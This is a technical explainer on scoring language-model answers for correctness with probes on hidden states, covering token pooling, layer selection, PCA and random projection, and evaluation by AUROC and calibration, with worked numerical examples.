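# Scoring generated answers from hidden states across transformer layers

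## Hidden states, candidate answers and how scores are tested

Hidden-state scoring uses the numbers a language model computes while writing an answer to estimate whether that answer is correct. A small classifier takes some of those numbers as input and returns a score. A system can use the score to choose among several answers, or to reject a single answer that is probably wrong. Most of the research dates from 2025 and 2026 and concerns open-weight models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, which anyone can download.

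Language models usually draw each piece of text at random from a probability distribution, so asking the same question eight times gives eight candidate answers, some right and some wrong. Often at least one is right, and scoring is needed to find it. In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) sampled eight solutions per problem from Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. At least one solution was correct for 87.1% of the problems. Their hidden-state classifier picked a correct solution for 56.8% of the problems, compared with 52.3% for a compact classifier that uses only the text.

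### From tokens to hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Llama 3 tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token on English text, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), so a 500-token answer is about 2,000 characters long.

The model first turns each token into a vector, the embedding, and then passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds something to it:

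$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \Delta h^{(\ell)}_{\text{attention}} + \Delta h^{(\ell)}_{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The hidden state $h^{(\ell)}$ is the vector for one token after layer $\ell$, and $h^{(0)}$ is the token's embedding. Each layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back, so the hidden state is a running sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel between layers. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

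A hidden state depends on its own token and all earlier tokens, including those in the question, so only the states at the very end of an answer can reflect the whole answer. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where it stays unless a later layer removes it, so neighbouring layers carry much of the same information.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a 500-token answer produces 500 × 32 × 4,096 numbers, or about 65.5 million. At two bytes each, eight candidate answers take up roughly a gigabyte. The shortage of training data is a bigger problem than storage. In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) trained their classifier on about 5,000 answers per benchmark, far too few to fit a model with 65 million inputs. Answers also differ in length, while an ordinary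 classifier takes a fixed number of inputs. Pooling and projection address these problems by reducing many tokens to one vector and shortening the vectors.

### Other ways to judge an answer

The simplest alternative is majority voting, which returns the most common final answer among the samples. It needs no training, but it requires several samples per question and final answers that a program can compare. It fails when the model makes the same mistake in most samples.

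A model computes token probabilities as it generates an answer, and multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer. However, that product depends heavily on length and wording. In an example from *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), a model gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates". Piotrowski and colleagues found that, on simple linear equations, Llama 3.1 8B tended to give higher probability to the closing tokens of its wrong answers than to those of its right ones.

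A verifier is any system that scores answers for correctness, and the most common kind is a reward model that works from text. This is a second model, often a full language model, that processes the question and the answer and outputs a score. An outcome reward model scores the finished answer, and a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Reward models can be very accurate, and one process reward model with 7 billion parameters still outperformed Li and Zhu's classifier on the harder mathematics sets. But a reward model has to process every candidate again from the beginning, and it may be as large as the model that wrote the answers.

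Scoring hidden states takes little computation because they already exist when generation ends. Li and Zhu's classifier has about 2 million parameters and uses roughly five orders of magnitude less computation per candidate than a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Piotrowski and colleagues tested answers to 1,319 school mathematics questions. A text-based verifier took nearly 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU, while their classifier took 3.4 seconds on a laptop processor. These figures exclude the work of generating the answers. With generation included, the same researchers estimate a saving of no more than a factor of two when the verifier and generator are of similar size. They also note that extracting the hidden states can slow a system down.

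The method also requires access to the model's internals. It doesn't work with a commercial interface that returns only text, unless one runs the text through an open-weight model and uses that model's hidden states, which requires the additional pass again. Training also requires answers labeled for correctness. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of methods for estimating a model's uncertainty, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) describe the choice as a trade-off between the computation needed for sampling and the work of labeling and training.

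### Measures

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the hidden states of a frozen model, that is, one whose own parameters stay as they are. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant $b$, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

For one hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B this means 4,097 numbers to learn. A sum of 1.1 becomes a probability of 0.75.

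Best-of-N means sampling N candidates and returning the one with the highest score. No selection method can be more accurate than oracle pass@N, the share of questions with at least one correct candidate. If 87 out of 100 questions have a correct answer among eight samples, accuracy can't exceed 87%. Weighted majority voting combines best-of-N with majority voting. It adds up the scores of all candidates with the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total, so one "15" with a score of 0.7 beats three "12"s with 0.2 each, which total 0.6.

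Accuracy after selection depends on N and on the quality of the samples, so researchers also report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. Chance level is 0.5, and 1.0 is perfect. For example, if two correct answers score 0.8 and 0.4 and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

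AUROC depends on which pairs of correct and incorrect answers are compared. Pooled AUROC mixes the answers to all questions. Within-question AUROC compares only answers to the same question and then averages over questions, leaving out those where every candidate is right or every candidate is wrong. Pooled AUROC can be high even when within-question AUROC is at chance. Suppose a score depends only on the question. An easy question has nine correct candidates and one incorrect, and all ten get 0.9. A hard question has one correct candidate and nine incorrect, and all ten get 0.1. The pooled AUROC is 0.90, but the AUROC within each question is 0.5, and best-of-10 with these scores is a random pick. The main dispute in the field is how closely real probes resemble this example.

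Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If scores are calibrated, about 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are correct. The scores in the example above are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between answers. Calibration matters more for rejection, where the threshold should correspond to an actual probability of being correct. Halving every score would leave both kinds of AUROC unchanged but make calibrated scores too low. Expected calibration error measures calibration by sorting predictions into bins, often ten, and averaging the gaps between prediction and frequency. For example, a bin with a mean prediction of 0.80 in which 65% of answers are correct has a gap of 0.15. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so it reflects both calibration and how well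 the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A lower Brier score is better, and always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, Piotrowski and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.86 for their hidden-state classifier, 0.78 for token probabilities and 0.68 for asking the model to rate its own confidence from 1 to 10. Two text-based verifiers, each trained on more than 250,000 examples, reached 0.81 and 0.88.

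Liang and colleagues found much smaller differences on short factual questions. They gave a probe features from the meanings of 20 sampled answers, then added token probabilities, then hidden states. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.882 to 0.894 to 0.899. The largest gain from adding hidden states was from 0.929 to 0.965, for a Qwen model on another factual dataset. These figures measure what hidden states add to the other signals, not how well they perform alone. The gain looks modest for a system that already generates 20 samples per question, and the better argument for hidden states is that they need only one. Both studies report pooled AUROC, so neither shows which signal is best for choosing among answers to one question.

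### Early work

The term "probe" goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which trained a separate linear classifier on the output of each layer of image-recognition networks, without influencing the networks themselves. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Later layers arrange the information about the picture so that a linear classifier can use it, but they do not contain more of it, since each layer computes its output from the one before. Because some layers had millions of features, Alain and Bengio suggested keeping a random subset, learning a projection or pooling.

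Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked whether language models can predict if their own answers are correct. In one experiment, they showed a model an answer it had written and asked whether the answer was true or false. When the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave "true" a probability above 50%, the answer was far more likely to be correct than its answers in general.

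In another experiment, they added a small output to the model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, the chance that the model would answer correctly. The training labels came from 30 sampled answers per question. The training changed the whole model, so this was not strictly a probe. On new trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.864. After training on trivia alone, the AUROC on arithmetic was higher, at 0.928, but the probabilities were poor, with a Brier score of 0.194, compared with 0.042 when the training data included arithmetic.

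A predictor that works from the question alone gives every candidate answer to that question the same score, as in the example of the easy and the hard question. Kadavath and colleagues warned of a related problem in a footnote, that the model might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether it knows the answer. They partly tested this with two models trained on different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which is weak evidence against the simplest version of this concern.

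Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier directly on hidden states. They composed 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, fed them to two models with 32 layers each, and recorded the hidden state at the final word. For each of five layers, they trained a separate small neural network on five topics and tested it on the sixth. The best layer was the 20th for OPT-6.7b, an older model from Meta, with an average accuracy of 71%, and the 16th for Llama 2 7B, with 83%. The last layer was less accurate, at 64% for OPT-6.7b and 71% for Llama 2 7B.

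Sentences that the model had written itself were harder to classify. The best accuracy on 245 sentences from OPT-6.7b was 64%, this time using the 28th layer. But the AUROC was 0.76, and a threshold chosen on held-out sentences raised the accuracy to 71%, so part of the error came from poor calibration. Azaria and Mitchell proposed combining several layers and using every word instead of only the final one. For longer responses, they also suggested subtracting the activations after the previous statement from those after the current one.

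Later methods use many layers and tokens instead of one of each. Piotrowski and colleagues use five layers and the last 16 tokens, or 80 hidden states per answer. These contain half a percent of the 65.5 million numbers in all the hidden states of a 500-token answer. Li and Zhu take one hidden state at the end of each reasoning step, and their best variant joins the last four layers.

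## Building a fixed-length feature vector from a generation

For an answer of $T$ tokens, a model with $L$ layers and hidden states of width $d$ produces an $(L+1) \times T \times d$ array of values, where the extra layer is the embedding. Since $T$ varies from answer to answer, a fixed-length vector cannot keep the token axis. Most methods also shrink the layer and width axes.

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, split this reduction into two stages. They first summarise the tokens within each layer and then combine the layer summaries:

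$$v^{(\ell)} = A_{\text{token}}^{(\ell)}\big(h_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, h_T^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad v = A_{\text{layer}}\big(v^{(0)}, \dots, v^{(L)}\big)$$

Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $\ell$, $v^{(\ell)}$ is the summary of layer $\ell$, and $v$ is the feature vector. Either function can be a plain average. In Meyoyan and Del Corro's version, $v$ has the same width as a single hidden state. If the layer function can also concatenate the summaries, this form covers most methods in this literature.

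The trajectory probes of Yudin (2026) use a compact feature vector. For each candidate answer from Llama 3.1 8B, Yudin takes eight evenly spaced layers and computes the mean, standard deviation and final value of each layer's hidden states over the answer. A projection shortens each of these vectors from 4,096 numbers to 256, and concatenating them gives 8 × 3 × 256 = 6,144 features. Without the projection there would be 98,304, still far fewer than the 65.5 million numbers that the model's 32 layers produce for a 500-token answer.

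### Extracting the hidden states

Software can save the hidden states while the model generates, or run the finished text through the model again. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) uses an extra pass over the prompt and answer, which returns the hidden states from every layer for every token at once. This is easier to program but requires an extra pass for each candidate answer.

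The two routes can also differ at the last token. During generation, a model computes a token's hidden state only when it takes that token as input to predict the next one. The last token it samples, usually an end marker, is never used as input, so it has no hidden state. An extra pass computes one if the text includes that token. A probe trained on saved states may therefore receive the state of a different "last token" when applied to an extra pass.

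Numerical precision also matters. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) score answers from any model by running them through a separate open-weight model. When they accidentally fitted probes at one precision and applied them at another during development, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

The hidden states of the prompt are the same for every candidate answer to a question, so features built from them alone can't help choose among the candidates. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) uses only the hidden states at the last prompt token to predict, before the model writes any code, whether that code will pass its tests.

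Leaving the prompt in an average causes a less obvious problem. With $P$ prompt tokens and $T$ answer tokens, the average over the whole text is

$$\frac{P\,\mu_{\text{prompt}} + T\,\mu_{\text{answer}}}{P + T}$$

A 100-token prompt contributes half of this average if the answer has 100 tokens and a tenth if it has 900, so the feature partly encodes the answer's length. Rathmayr and colleagues average over the answer tokens alone. Software that processes several answers together pads the shorter ones with filler tokens, which also have to be left out of the average.

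Layer numbers often cause off-by-one errors. If the embedding counts as layer 0, a model with 28 layers has 29 entries, as in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which extracts 29 × 2,048 numbers per question. In a list that omits the embedding and starts at zero, layer 22 is at position 21. Counting from the end, as Rathmayr and colleagues do, avoids the problem. In a 36-layer model, entry −15 is the output of layer 22 whether or not the list includes the embedding.

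The final hidden state may also be on a different scale from the rest. Before a Llama model converts its last hidden state into token probabilities, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its components and multiplies each component by a learned constant. Hugging Face's Transformers library returns the last hidden state of a Llama model with this normalisation applied, but the earlier ones without it. Normalising removes the vector's magnitude, and no later rescaling of features can restore it. Subtracting the second-last hidden state from the last also doesn't give what the last layer added. Anyone who needs that difference has to record the last layer's output directly.

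### Choosing layers

Neighbouring layers encode much of the same information, so taking every fourth layer loses less than three quarters of the total. A simple way to choose $K$ evenly spaced layers out of $L$ is to take layers $\text{round}(kL/K)$ for $k = 1, \dots, K$. For eight layers out of 32, this gives layers 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 32.

Other methods use far fewer layers or all of them. Rathmayr and colleagues use one layer near the middle, and Li and Zhu's best variant joins the last four. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of features, including the token averages of all layers joined end to end. For Llama 3.1 8B, that gives 33 × 4,096 = 135,168 values. They trained on about 800 answers for most datasets, so there were roughly 170 values per training answer, and the additional layers did not always improve the results. Another of their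 features averages over both tokens and layers, which reduces the count to 4,096 but no longer distinguishes between layers.

Comparing models by their best layer can favor deeper models, which may have more layers to choose from and so more chances of a high score by luck. The preliminary runs of *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which tests what models represent about the letters in words, had this problem because they took every fourth layer and reported the best. The final runs use twelve evenly spaced layers in every model. Choosing the layer on separate data removes the advantage of having more layers. In the final runs, the best layer's accuracy exceeded that of a layer chosen this way by 0.001 to 0.019 on average, depending on the task.

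Looped models run the same layers several times, so each layer has one hidden state per loop and the features need a loop index as well. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) averages hidden states over tokens at three layers in each of four loops, which gives twelve blocks. The three layers were chosen using earlier results from the last loop, so they may suit later loops better than earlier ones.

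### Pooling over tokens

The usual summaries treat each of the $d$ dimensions separately:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(h_t - \mu)^2}, \qquad m = \max_{t} h_t, \qquad h_{\text{last}} = h_T$$

Take a toy model with two layers and two dimensions that has written three tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Mean | Standard deviation | Last |
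|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 2) | (2, 4) | (2, 2) | (0.82, 1.63) | (2, 4) |
| Layer 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (3, 4) | (1, 2) | (1.41, 1.41) | (3, 4) |

Concatenating the three summaries from each layer gives twelve features: 2, 2, 0.82, 1.63, 2, 4, 1, 2, 1.41, 1.41, 3, 4. A 300-token answer from the same model would also give twelve features.

None of this requires storing every token. A program can keep a running mean $\mu_t$ and a running sum of squared deviations $M_t$, both starting at zero, and update them after each token:

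$$\mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \frac{h_t - \mu_{t-1}}{t}, \qquad M_t = M_{t-1} + (h_t - \mu_{t-1})(h_t - \mu_t)$$

After the last token, the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{M_T / T}$. The first dimension of layer 1 in the toy example has the values 1, 3 and 2. The running mean after each token is 1, 2 and 2, and $M$ is 0, 2 and 2. The variance is therefore 2/3 and the standard deviation 0.82, as in the table. For eight layers of Llama 3.1 8B, storing the mean, $M$ and the latest state takes 98,304 numbers, however long the answer gets. Storing the hidden states of every token in a 500-token answer would take 16.4 million numbers for the same layers.

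The running form is also safer than averaging the squares and subtracting the squared mean, which loses accuracy when the two are close. The largest number in the 16-bit format fp16 is 65,504, so squaring an activation of 300 overflows. It makes sense to do these sums in 32 bits even if the model runs in 16.

The mean and standard deviation don't depend on the order of the states. Reversing the three states in layer 1 of the toy example leaves both unchanged, though it changes the last state from (2, 4) to (1, 0). Reordering the words could still change the mean and standard deviation, because each state depends on the words before it. Only the last-token part of the features depends on where in the answer a state occurred, although Yudin calls the features a trajectory fingerprint.

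Averaging also dilutes rare events. Suppose one dimension is 0 for 499 tokens and 10 for a single token, perhaps where a calculation goes wrong. The mean is 0.02, the standard deviation 0.45 and the maximum 10. The maximum preserves the event but not its position or frequency. It also misses large negative values, which the minimum would capture.

Pooling hidden states into a fixed-length vector does not fully remove information about the answer's length. The mean does not contain length directly, but the maximum tends to grow with the number of tokens. For independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected maximum is about 2.5 for 100 draws and 3.0 for 500. The last state can also show that an answer hit the length limit mid-sentence, and such answers are usually wrong. If an answer is a single token, the standard deviation is zero and the mean equals the last state, so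 Yudin's three statistics contain no more information than the last state alone.

The summaries also behave differently over time when used to monitor generation. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) compute a probability after every token of a long chain of reasoning. When they used only the latest state, the probability moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. A running mean is smooth but reacts less and less, since token 1,000 shifts it by only a thousandth of that token's deviation from the previous mean. They settled on a running maximum, computed after a small network transforms each hidden state. An earlier version of the abstract put average pooling near chance for predicting the model's behaviour, while the later version reports an average AUROC of 0.913 for predicting harmful responses. Comparisons of pooling methods evidently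 depend heavily on the set-up.

#### Learned weights

A weighted average can let the data decide which tokens matter. EleutherAI, a research group, calls its version an attention probe. In its simplest form, with one set of weights, the summary is

$$v = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t + \beta t}}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} e^{q \cdot h_s + \beta s}}$$

An attention probe learns a vector $q$, which weights tokens by content, and a number $\beta$, which favours early or late positions. If both are zero, the result is the mean of the hidden states. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the result approaches the last token's hidden state. In EleutherAI's tests, the probe mostly outperformed mean pooling when it used eight sets of weights, but the results were mixed when it used one.

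Meyoyan and Del Corro's lightest learned method is similar, but it uses $\tanh(w \cdot h_t)$ in the exponent and has no position term. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, no token can get more than about 7.4 times the weight of another. Among 500 tokens, one token can receive at most 1.5% of the total weight, so the result is closer to a mildly weighted average than to a selection of one decisive token. Across the 29 layers of Llama 3.2 3B, one layer can receive up to 21%, so the method can emphasise a layer more strongly than a token.

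Their most elaborate method applies self-attention, which lets each token's summary draw on every other token, and then pools the results. They tested the methods on detecting toxic user prompts with Llama 3.2 3B. Fixed pooling had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 73.5. The weighted average reached 80.5 with about 100,000 learned parameters, and self-attention reached 84.5 with 35 million. The extra computation raised the time per prompt from 26 milliseconds to 30 for fixed pooling, 31 for the weighted average and 40 for self-attention.

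This is weaker evidence against fixed pooling than it seems. Meyoyan and Del Corro's fixed version pools over layers as well as tokens, so it produces 3,072 numbers in total instead of one block per layer. Its results also varied widely with the learning rate. They trained it with AdamW, and EleutherAI found that mean probes improved when it replaced AdamW with LBFGS, a training algorithm that suits small linear models. The correctness of an answer may also depend on the whole text, unlike the toxicity of a prompt, which may show in a few words anywhere in it.

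#### Step boundaries and differences

Reasoning often comes in steps, and the hidden state at the end of a step can reflect everything up to that point. *TrajSelector* (2025) extracts one state per step. This shortens the token axis, but its length still varies with the number of steps. *TrajSelector* handles this by scoring each step with a 0.6-billion-parameter verifier and pooling the scores.

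A delta feature subtracts the state at the start of a span from the state at its end. In layer 1 of the toy example, it is (2, 4) − (1, 0) = (1, 4). Clue, a method in *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (2026), computes this difference over the reasoning part of an answer, then checks whether it is closer to the average for correct answers or for incorrect ones.

The subtraction is meant to remove what the start and end have in common, such as the topic. But if the span opens with a fixed marker directly after the prompt, the starting state is the same for all candidates to that question. A linear probe with weights $w$ then gives

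$$w \cdot (h_{\text{end}} - h_{\text{start}}) = w \cdot h_{\text{end}} - c$$

where $c$ depends only on the question. With the same weights, the delta feature ranks the candidates exactly as the last state does. It can still help by making different questions more comparable, which may lead training to better weights.

Differences can also describe the path between the start and end states. *Tracing the Traces* measures the change from start to end, the total change accumulated along the way, and how far the intermediate changes lead towards the final state. Two answers can have the same start and end but different accumulated change if one moves steadily and the other moves back and forth. These features keep some information about order in only a few numbers.

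"Trajectory" sometimes means a path through the layers instead. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues treat successive layers as refinements of one state and study how that state changes from layer to layer because, they argue, probes on a single layer tend to learn superficial word patterns.

### Projection

A projection multiplies a vector $x$ of width $d$ by a matrix $W$ with $k$ rows, leaving $k$ numbers. The matrix can be computed from the variance of the data, drawn at random, or trained on labels.

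#### Principal component analysis

PCA finds the direction in which the training vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. The first $k$ directions become the rows of $W$, and the features are $W(x - \bar{x})$, where $\bar{x}$ is the training mean. PCA doesn't use labels, so it can discard the information that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. For example, hidden states might have a variance of 100 along a direction that tracks the topic and a variance of 1 along another, where correct answers sit at +1 and incorrect ones at −1. Reducing these two dimensions to one by PCA would keep 99% of the variance but lose the second direction.

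Real hidden states resemble this example to some extent. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, fed factual and hallucinated texts to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The direction from the average factual state to the average hallucinated one accounted for less than 3% of the variance, but removing it reduced AUROC to 0.499. Partial least squares, a projection that uses labels, outperformed a variance-based projection by 0.926 to 0.795 in one comparison, but only by 0.941 to 0.929 in another. A probe on the full hidden state reached 0.952. So PCA can discard a useful direction, but whether it does depends on the data and the number of components kept.

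The share of variance that PCA retains is therefore a poor guide to quality. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) joins the states of three tokens into 10,752 numbers and reduces them to 128 components, which retain 52.7% of the variance in one layer. The discarded variance may be irrelevant to the task or may contain most of what a probe needs, and the only way to find out is to measure the probe's accuracy on new data.

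PCA can improve a probe by preventing overfitting. Rathmayr and colleagues trained a probe on 15,090 answers to detect claims that a source text did not support. With all 5,120 dimensions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on the training answers but only 0.801 on the test answers. The test AUROC rose to 0.892 with 256 principal components and 0.894 with 512.

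However, the default penalty on large weights was too weak for the full-width probe. With a penalty chosen by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data, full width beat 512 components by 0.006 to 0.010 in all four models tested. PCA had acted like a stronger penalty, and it was kept because it worked without a search for the right setting. It is convenient for small datasets, but these results give no reason to think that the leading components are especially informative about correctness.

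PCA also can't find more useful components than there are training examples. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore sets the number of components to the smallest of 200, the number of examples and the width. Di Cicco keeps enough components to explain 95% of the variance. With 80% of the 444 programming tasks used for training, that can be at most 354 components out of 2,560 dimensions.

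The training mean and the components must come from training data only. If test answers help determine them, the features adapt to those answers, which would not happen with new ones. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, a single unusual test answer can largely determine a component. This leak is smaller than training on test labels, but it makes the test less realistic. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) refits its 256 components for each split of the data and keeps problems built from the same template on one side of the split. Candidate answers to the same question must also stay on one side.

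Choosing the number of components by test results also leaks information from the test set. Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge that they chose 512 this way. The choice mattered little in their case, since test AUROC varied by at most 0.007 between 256 and 1,024 components.

#### Random projection

A random projection fills a matrix $R$ with independent draws from a standard normal distribution and computes $z = Rx/\sqrt{k}$. The matrix is drawn without using any data, so it can't leak anything from the test set, and a program can recreate it from a seed.

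The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such a projection roughly preserves distances. In the form used by scikit-learn's *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss bound for embedding with random projections*, all squared distances among $n$ points stay within a factor of $1 - \varepsilon$ to $1 + \varepsilon$, with good probability, if

$$k \geq \frac{4 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3}$$

The formula does not depend on the original width $d$. For 10,000 answers and $k = 256$, the denominator must be at least 4 × 9.21 / 256 = 0.144, which gives $\varepsilon \approx 0.77$. The guarantee therefore allows a squared distance to shrink to 23% of its original value or grow to 177%. Guaranteeing squared distances to within 10% for 10,000 answers requires 7,894 dimensions, according to scikit-learn's *johnson_lindenstrauss_min_dim*, which is almost twice the width of a hidden state in Llama 3.1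 8B.

The bound is loose because it covers the worst of about 50 million pairs. For any one pair, the typical error in the squared distance is $\sqrt{2/k}$, or 9% for 256 dimensions. Scikit-learn's example projects 300 text documents from 130,107 dimensions to 300, using a matrix of mostly zeros. The ratio of new to old squared distances averaged 1.02, with a standard deviation of 0.17. With 1,000 dimensions, the standard deviation fell to 0.09.

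A linear probe uses inner products instead of distances, and a similar guarantee exists for those. *Time and Memory Trade-off of KV-Cache Compression in Tensor Transformer Decoding* (2025) states that the error in the inner product of two vectors is at most $\varepsilon$ times the product of their lengths. This bound is of little use if the scores of correct and incorrect answers differ by far less than that product.

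Projecting onto a random 256-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space keeps, on average, one sixteenth of a vector's squared length, and so about a quarter of its length. If the noise were equally strong in all directions, the gap a probe uses to separate correct from incorrect answers would also shrink to about a quarter, measured in standard deviations. Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so the actual loss could be quite different, and the choice of 256 dimensions has to be based on experiments.

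The number of dimensions needed varies considerably, as work in other fields shows. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) uses features from image models to predict brain activity. For one model, random projections needed about 30,000 to 50,000 dimensions to match the unprojected features, although most of the improvement came with far fewer.

#### Learned projection

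Training a projection on labels can help it keep the information relevant to the task. *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration* (2026) compares random projection, PCA and a trained projection of the same size in text search, on cases with a misleading passage. With 11 or 32 dimensions, random projection and PCA left that passage among the top ten results in 53% to 97% of cases, while a projection trained to exclude such passages never did. The difference between a right and a wrong answer may also be small relative to everything else in the hidden state, but this is an analogy from another task.

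A learned matrix from 4,096 to 256 dimensions has about a million parameters, or 200 for each of the 5,000 or so training answers that Piotrowski and colleagues had per benchmark. And if a linear probe follows it directly, the extra parameters achieve nothing in principle. For a probe with weights $w$ on projected features,

$$w \cdot (Wx) = (W^{\top} w) \cdot x$$

so the two steps amount to one linear probe on the full hidden state. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses this identity to convert probes trained on 64 principal components back to full width. It holds for random matrices too. Every linear projection restricts which probes training can find, and none makes a linear probe more expressive. Learning a projection is more useful when a nonlinear step follows, such as a maximum over tokens.

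#### Before or after pooling

Projecting each token and then averaging gives the same result as averaging and then projecting. The order doesn't matter for the last state either, but it does for the standard deviation and the maximum. Suppose the toy example's projection multiplies the first dimension by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, then adds the results. In layer 1, the mean (2, 2) becomes 2.8. The three tokens become 0.6, 3.4 and 4.4, which also average 2.8. The standard deviation of these projected values is 1.61, but projecting the standard deviations from the table, 0.82 and 1.63, gives 1.80.

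The value of 1.61 measures how much the answer varies along one direction, while 1.80 mixes separate variations and has no such interpretation, although it may still be useful as input to a probe. Projecting first also saves memory, since the running sums then have 256 entries per layer instead of 4,096. But the projection must be ready before generation starts, and with PCA the components must be fitted to individual tokens.

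### Scaling and joining the blocks

Features differ in scale, and training usually penalises all weights equally. A feature with large values needs only a small weight to affect the score, so it largely escapes the penalty. The standard remedy subtracts each feature's training mean and divides by its training standard deviation:

$$\tilde{f}_j = \frac{f_j - \mu_j^{\text{train}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{train}}}$$

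Srey and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero for features that never change. As with PCA, both numbers must come from the training data.

Rathmayr and colleagues standardise before PCA. Otherwise the few dimensions with the largest values would determine the first components. Standardising again after PCA is riskier because it scales up components with very little variance, which may be mostly noise, to match the rest. When Lee and colleagues applied whitening, a related rescaling, to full hidden states, AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790. The drop should be smaller when only the leading components are kept, since the components with the least variance have been removed. Dividing each block by a single number is a milder way to put layers on a common scale.

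It is usually better to project each block separately than to join the blocks first. Yudin's 24 blocks of 4,096 numbers would need 24 matrices with about 25 million entries in all, while a single matrix from 98,304 to 6,144 dimensions would have 604 million. Separate projection also guarantees 256 features for each layer and statistic, whereas a joint PCA could use most of its components for whichever block varies most. *Select or Project?* (2026) also projects separately, applying a different random matrix to each model component's gradients, which determine how training changes the model, and then joining the results.

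Yudin's abstract does not specify whether the projection is random, learned or based on PCA. The vector has 6,144 entries in each case, but PCA would need more than 256 training answers to fill each block and a learned matrix would need many more, while a random matrix would need none. Stored as 16-bit numbers, the vector takes up about 12 kilobytes per candidate, compared with 131 megabytes for the output of all 32 layers over a 500-token answer.

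The same vector can include features other than hidden states. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* applies PCA to each block of hidden states, then appends surface features of the text without reducing them. A single number such as the answer's length could otherwise have little effect alongside thousands of hidden-state dimensions.

### One number per layer

A method can reduce each layer to a number before combining layers, instead of joining their vectors. Chrabąszcz and colleagues train a separate probe for each layer and give only the probes' scores to a final classifier, so a 32-layer model yields at most 32 inputs. Lee and colleagues select the five layers with the best cross-validated AUROC, train a probe on each and average the five probabilities. Adding layers to their method does not increase the number of features per probe.

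A linear probe on joined layers has the score

$$b + \sum_{\ell} w^{(\ell)} \cdot v^{(\ell)}$$

Adding up the scores of separate probes produces a formula of the same form as a joint probe, but a joint probe fits all the weights together, so it can use contrasts between layers. For example, with a weight of +1 on a dimension in layer 20 and −1 on the same dimension in layer 16, it measures what layers 17 to 20 added to that dimension. Separate probes can't coordinate their weights in this way, but each has far fewer weights to learn, which matters with a few hundred or a few thousand labeled answers.

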